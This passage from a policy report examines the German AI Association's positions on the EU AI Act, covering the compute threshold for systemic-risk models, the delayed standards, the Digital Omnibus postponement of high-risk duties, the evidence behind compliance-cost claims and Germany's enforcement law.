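The association's worry about deployers has held up better. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study from October 2025, found that companies broadly welcomed the AI Act, but that those with high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, particularly for open-source models. The Act contributes to this by exempting most open-source developers from having to supply documentation to the companies that build on their models. The firm with the hiring tool could therefore still lack the information it needs if it chose an open-source model.

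### The computing threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In its statement on the December deal, the association had questioned this criterion because developers were moving towards smaller models that needed less hardware.

Anthropic's figures support the doubt. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

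The figures do not show that the strongest models escape the Act. Its threshold is a tenth of Anthropic's upper bound, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is still well above it. But later models could escape. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take only about 10^24 in 2026. A developer could then match a model that the EU had once considered a systemic risk and remain far below the threshold.

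The Commission can lower the computing-power threshold or designate a model that falls below it, so the rule is less rigid than the association suggested in 2023. The threshold would also be hard to replace. The association considered the number of business users a sounder criterion, but that number measures how widely a model has spread and is known only after release, while a developer can estimate computing power before training begins.

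## The effort to delay and simplify the AI Act

By the time the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the association was trying to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### The missing standards

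The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires a system to be accurate enough for its purpose but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or what score is good enough. Those details come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European Commission in May 2023 asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if one does, the law presumes that its product complies, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

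The standards were late. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, a study by the association and the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst, counted about 35 in preparation. They expected publication in early 2026, which would have left companies six to eight months to adapt, but the companies they interviewed said that adapting to a single standard takes about twelve. Some were even further behind. The standards bodies planned to vote on the quality management standard on 29 July 2026, four days before the duties began, and on a computer vision standard in September.

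A company could comply without standards, but it would have to pay for legal and technical opinions instead. The small firm with the hiring tool would have had to choose its own tests for accuracy and bias and hope that the authority accepted them.

### Abbou's two statements

In October 2025 the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 24 months. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Once the Commission decided that standards and other aids were ready, the duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. The latest start dates would be 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

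The same day, in the KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), Abbou called the draft a first ray of hope for AI companies in Europe. He said the Commission was responding to a long-standing demand of the association and many start-ups, and that companies would get the time they needed to adopt standards before penalties applied.

A day later, as president of the European AI Forum, he said almost the same thing, so he still held that post in November 2025. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) is largely a translation of the German release and includes the demands of the "AI Federal Association", a literal rendering of KI Bundesverband. The main differences in Abbou's quotation are that the demand now comes only from start-ups and that he also welcomes relief for fast-growing companies, in a sentence attributed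 to board member Robert Kilian in the German release.

The forum says it represents 13 national associations and clusters with over 3,000 members, but its release adds little independent support for the association's view. The borrowed sentence also suggests that somebody drafted these quotations for the occasion. They show the position Abbou was willing to endorse, though he might have argued for it differently in conversation.

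### What the association asked for in March 2026

On 13 March 2026, while Parliament and the Council were considering the proposal, the German AI Association published a detailed response, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The response lists Abbou first among its three contacts but doesn't quote him.

The association objected most to the starting mechanism. Companies can't plan staff and assessments around a decision that the Commission may take whenever it chooses, so the association wanted the law itself to name 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. But it also wanted these dates to move automatically if the standards came late. Companies would therefore still have had to follow the standards bodies' progress, though they would no longer have depended on the Commission's judgement.

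The association also supported relief for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown SME status. A funding round or rapid hiring can push a company past the SME limits, and it then faces more paperwork and higher maximum fines before it has built a compliance team. The proposal gave these companies simpler documentation requirements and lower maximum fines.

The association also backed amendments in Parliament against contracts in which a large customer requires a small supplier to take on legal duties even when the customer alone controls how the system is used. It had made a similar argument about foundation models in 2023.

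The association also wanted companies to "fill in once" the information that several compliance documents share. A single AI system can require a data-protection assessment, an assessment of data transfers abroad, a justification for using personal data and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. These documents address different legal questions, but each needs the same description of the system, its data and its security. The association proposed an EU template for this description and wanted a data-protection assessment to count towards the fundamental-rights assessment where the two overlap.

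### Where the association resisted deregulation

The association wanted to keep the fundamental-rights assessment, which some stakeholders had proposed abolishing, because it considered the assessment's purpose legitimate. It also called for adequate resources for the authorities that enforce the Act.

The association's most consequential objection concerned Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, but apply to those under Section B only through the law for their own sector. The association opposed moving industries from A to B because a company selling to several industries can reuse one set of documents under Section A but would need separate approvals under Section B. This position defended regulation but also suited software companies that sell to many industries. A manufacturer in a single sector might well prefer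 Section B.

Abbou's two organisations disagreed on this. In October the European AI Forum had recommended handling the duties for regulated products through existing sector laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the interview study Kilian wrote with Philipp Hacker and Jana Costas, also favoured moving towards the logic of Section B.

The association took inconsistent positions on AI literacy. Article 4 of the Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission proposed to remove this duty and instead have itself and the member states promote AI literacy. In one passage of its paper, the association welcomed the change because it would relieve companies of a burden, but in others it wanted to keep the duty, clarify it and exempt administrative staff. Such an exemption makes sense only if companies still have the duty. The association may have meant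 only that Article 4 should not disappear altogether, but legislators could have cited its paper for either position.

### How good the evidence was

*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presented the General Catalyst study's results and put the cost to SMEs of complying through standards at about €200,000 or more a year. The study's own range starts lower, with some companies expecting to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of their managers' time. Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, but the study doesn't make clear whether that would be an annual cost.

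The study summarises all this as €100,000 to €300,000 a year, a range with a midpoint of €200,000. Managers' time does not close the gap, because if a founder costs the company €150,000 a year, a fifth of that is only €30,000.

These figures are companies' own estimates of the cost of following standards that were not yet finished. Kilian and colleagues conceded that such sums might seem reasonable for makers of high-risk systems. They worried more about other companies, which might feel obliged to follow the same standards to reassure their customers.

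The authors disclosed their interests in the subject on the first page. Kilian sat on the association's board and ran CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Dominik Ebel also worked at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck worked at General Catalyst's institute. These interests partly conflict, because high cost estimates helped the association argue for a delay, while a testing company can expect more business once the duties apply.

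The sample is a bigger problem. It consisted of 23 organisations with 5 to 4,000 staff, including Rothe's company, Merantix. Any company that wanted a delay had a reason to give high estimates. Interviews like these can reveal what companies find difficult, but they can't establish what compliance typically costs.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* uses a more varied sample. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the paper. The association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. Costas handled the empirical part, while Kilian and Hacker wrote the legal and policy part. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews, most of them lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people with different backgrounds, including critics of a delay. Two researchers then sorted the statements into themes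 that emerged from the material.

The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 percent with the German banking rules the bank already followed. Other answers were contradictory. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment company Empion, said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that her company would be ready, but also that compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies. She described the Act as about a thousand pages long, but the official English text has 144. The interviews show what companies believed about the Act, and even mistaken beliefs can affect their decisions.

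In March, the association cited two of the companies interviewed for this study and called their cases "representative, not exceptional", but a hand-picked sample of this size can't show that.

Even without these samples, the standards bodies' own timetable supported the case for a delay. Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, confirmed from outside the association in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the standards would not be ready. He described heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation and governance.

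### The case against a delay

Two of the strongest critics appear in the Bertelsmann study itself. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties organisation, feared that a postponement would only ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He expected authorities to be lenient and short of staff at first anyway, which would give companies some time to adapt without a change in the law. A formal delay, however, would prevent authorities from pursuing even deliberate and very serious violations.

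Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights group, accused large technology companies of slowing the process and then using the delay to demand more time. Kilian and colleagues had found that large companies were strongly represented on the standards committee and small ones hardly took part. This fits Kolain's account but does not prove that the companies intended the delay. Leon Smith described experts quarrelling, which is a more ordinary explanation.

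Kolain suggested that if legislators wanted to help small companies, authorities could refrain from strict enforcement against SMEs for two years. This would have addressed Abbou's stated concern about penalties without giving the largest companies the same extra time. But a small supplier that did not comply would still have been breaking the law, and a cautious customer might have refused to buy from it.

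A delay also has effects beyond the new deadline, because systems already on the market when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their makers later change them substantially. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same could therefore remain exempt long after the deadline. The association supported this exemption. In his remarks of November 2025, Abbou discussed the time companies needed but not the applicants whom such tools would assess in the meantime.

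### The deal of May 2026

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of negotiations. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe caving in to Big Tech. The deal also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

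White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The law sets the dates the association had named. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. This gives makers of stand-alone systems 16 more months. The deal also extended some SME exemptions to small mid-caps, Digital Policy Alert reported.

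The association lost on several other points. It had wanted companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk to be exempt from registering it in an EU database, but the negotiators restored that requirement, according to the consultancy iason. They also cut the extra time for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. The association had asked for permission to use sensitive personal data wherever "necessary" to detect bias, but the final law allows this only where "strictly necessary", as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted.

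Machinery moved to Section B, the kind of change the association had opposed. The protection remains, because the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the rules under the machinery regulation. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives 2 August 2028 as the target date for these rules to apply.

### Germany's implementing law

Each member state also has to decide who enforces the Act. The German government's bill of March 2026 gave most of the enforcement to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in the financial companies it already oversees, and the sixteen federal states would supervise their own public bodies.

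Kilian, by then chief legal officer of the legal AI company Noxtua, assessed the bill for a Bundestag hearing on 23 March. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice of a central regulator but warned that the states might interpret the Act differently. A company selling software to schools across Germany could then face several sets of demands. He proposed that a lead authority draft common interpretations and that any state departing from them explain why. Abbou had raised the same concern at European level in 2024.

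Kilian also doubted that the 43 posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur were enough. Spain's AI authority had about 55 staff, although its remit was somewhat narrower and it had a much smaller AI industry to supervise. He wanted the regulator to grow automatically with its workload, partly so that it could advise companies and help write standards. His figures support Bering's prediction that the authorities would be short of staff when enforcement began.
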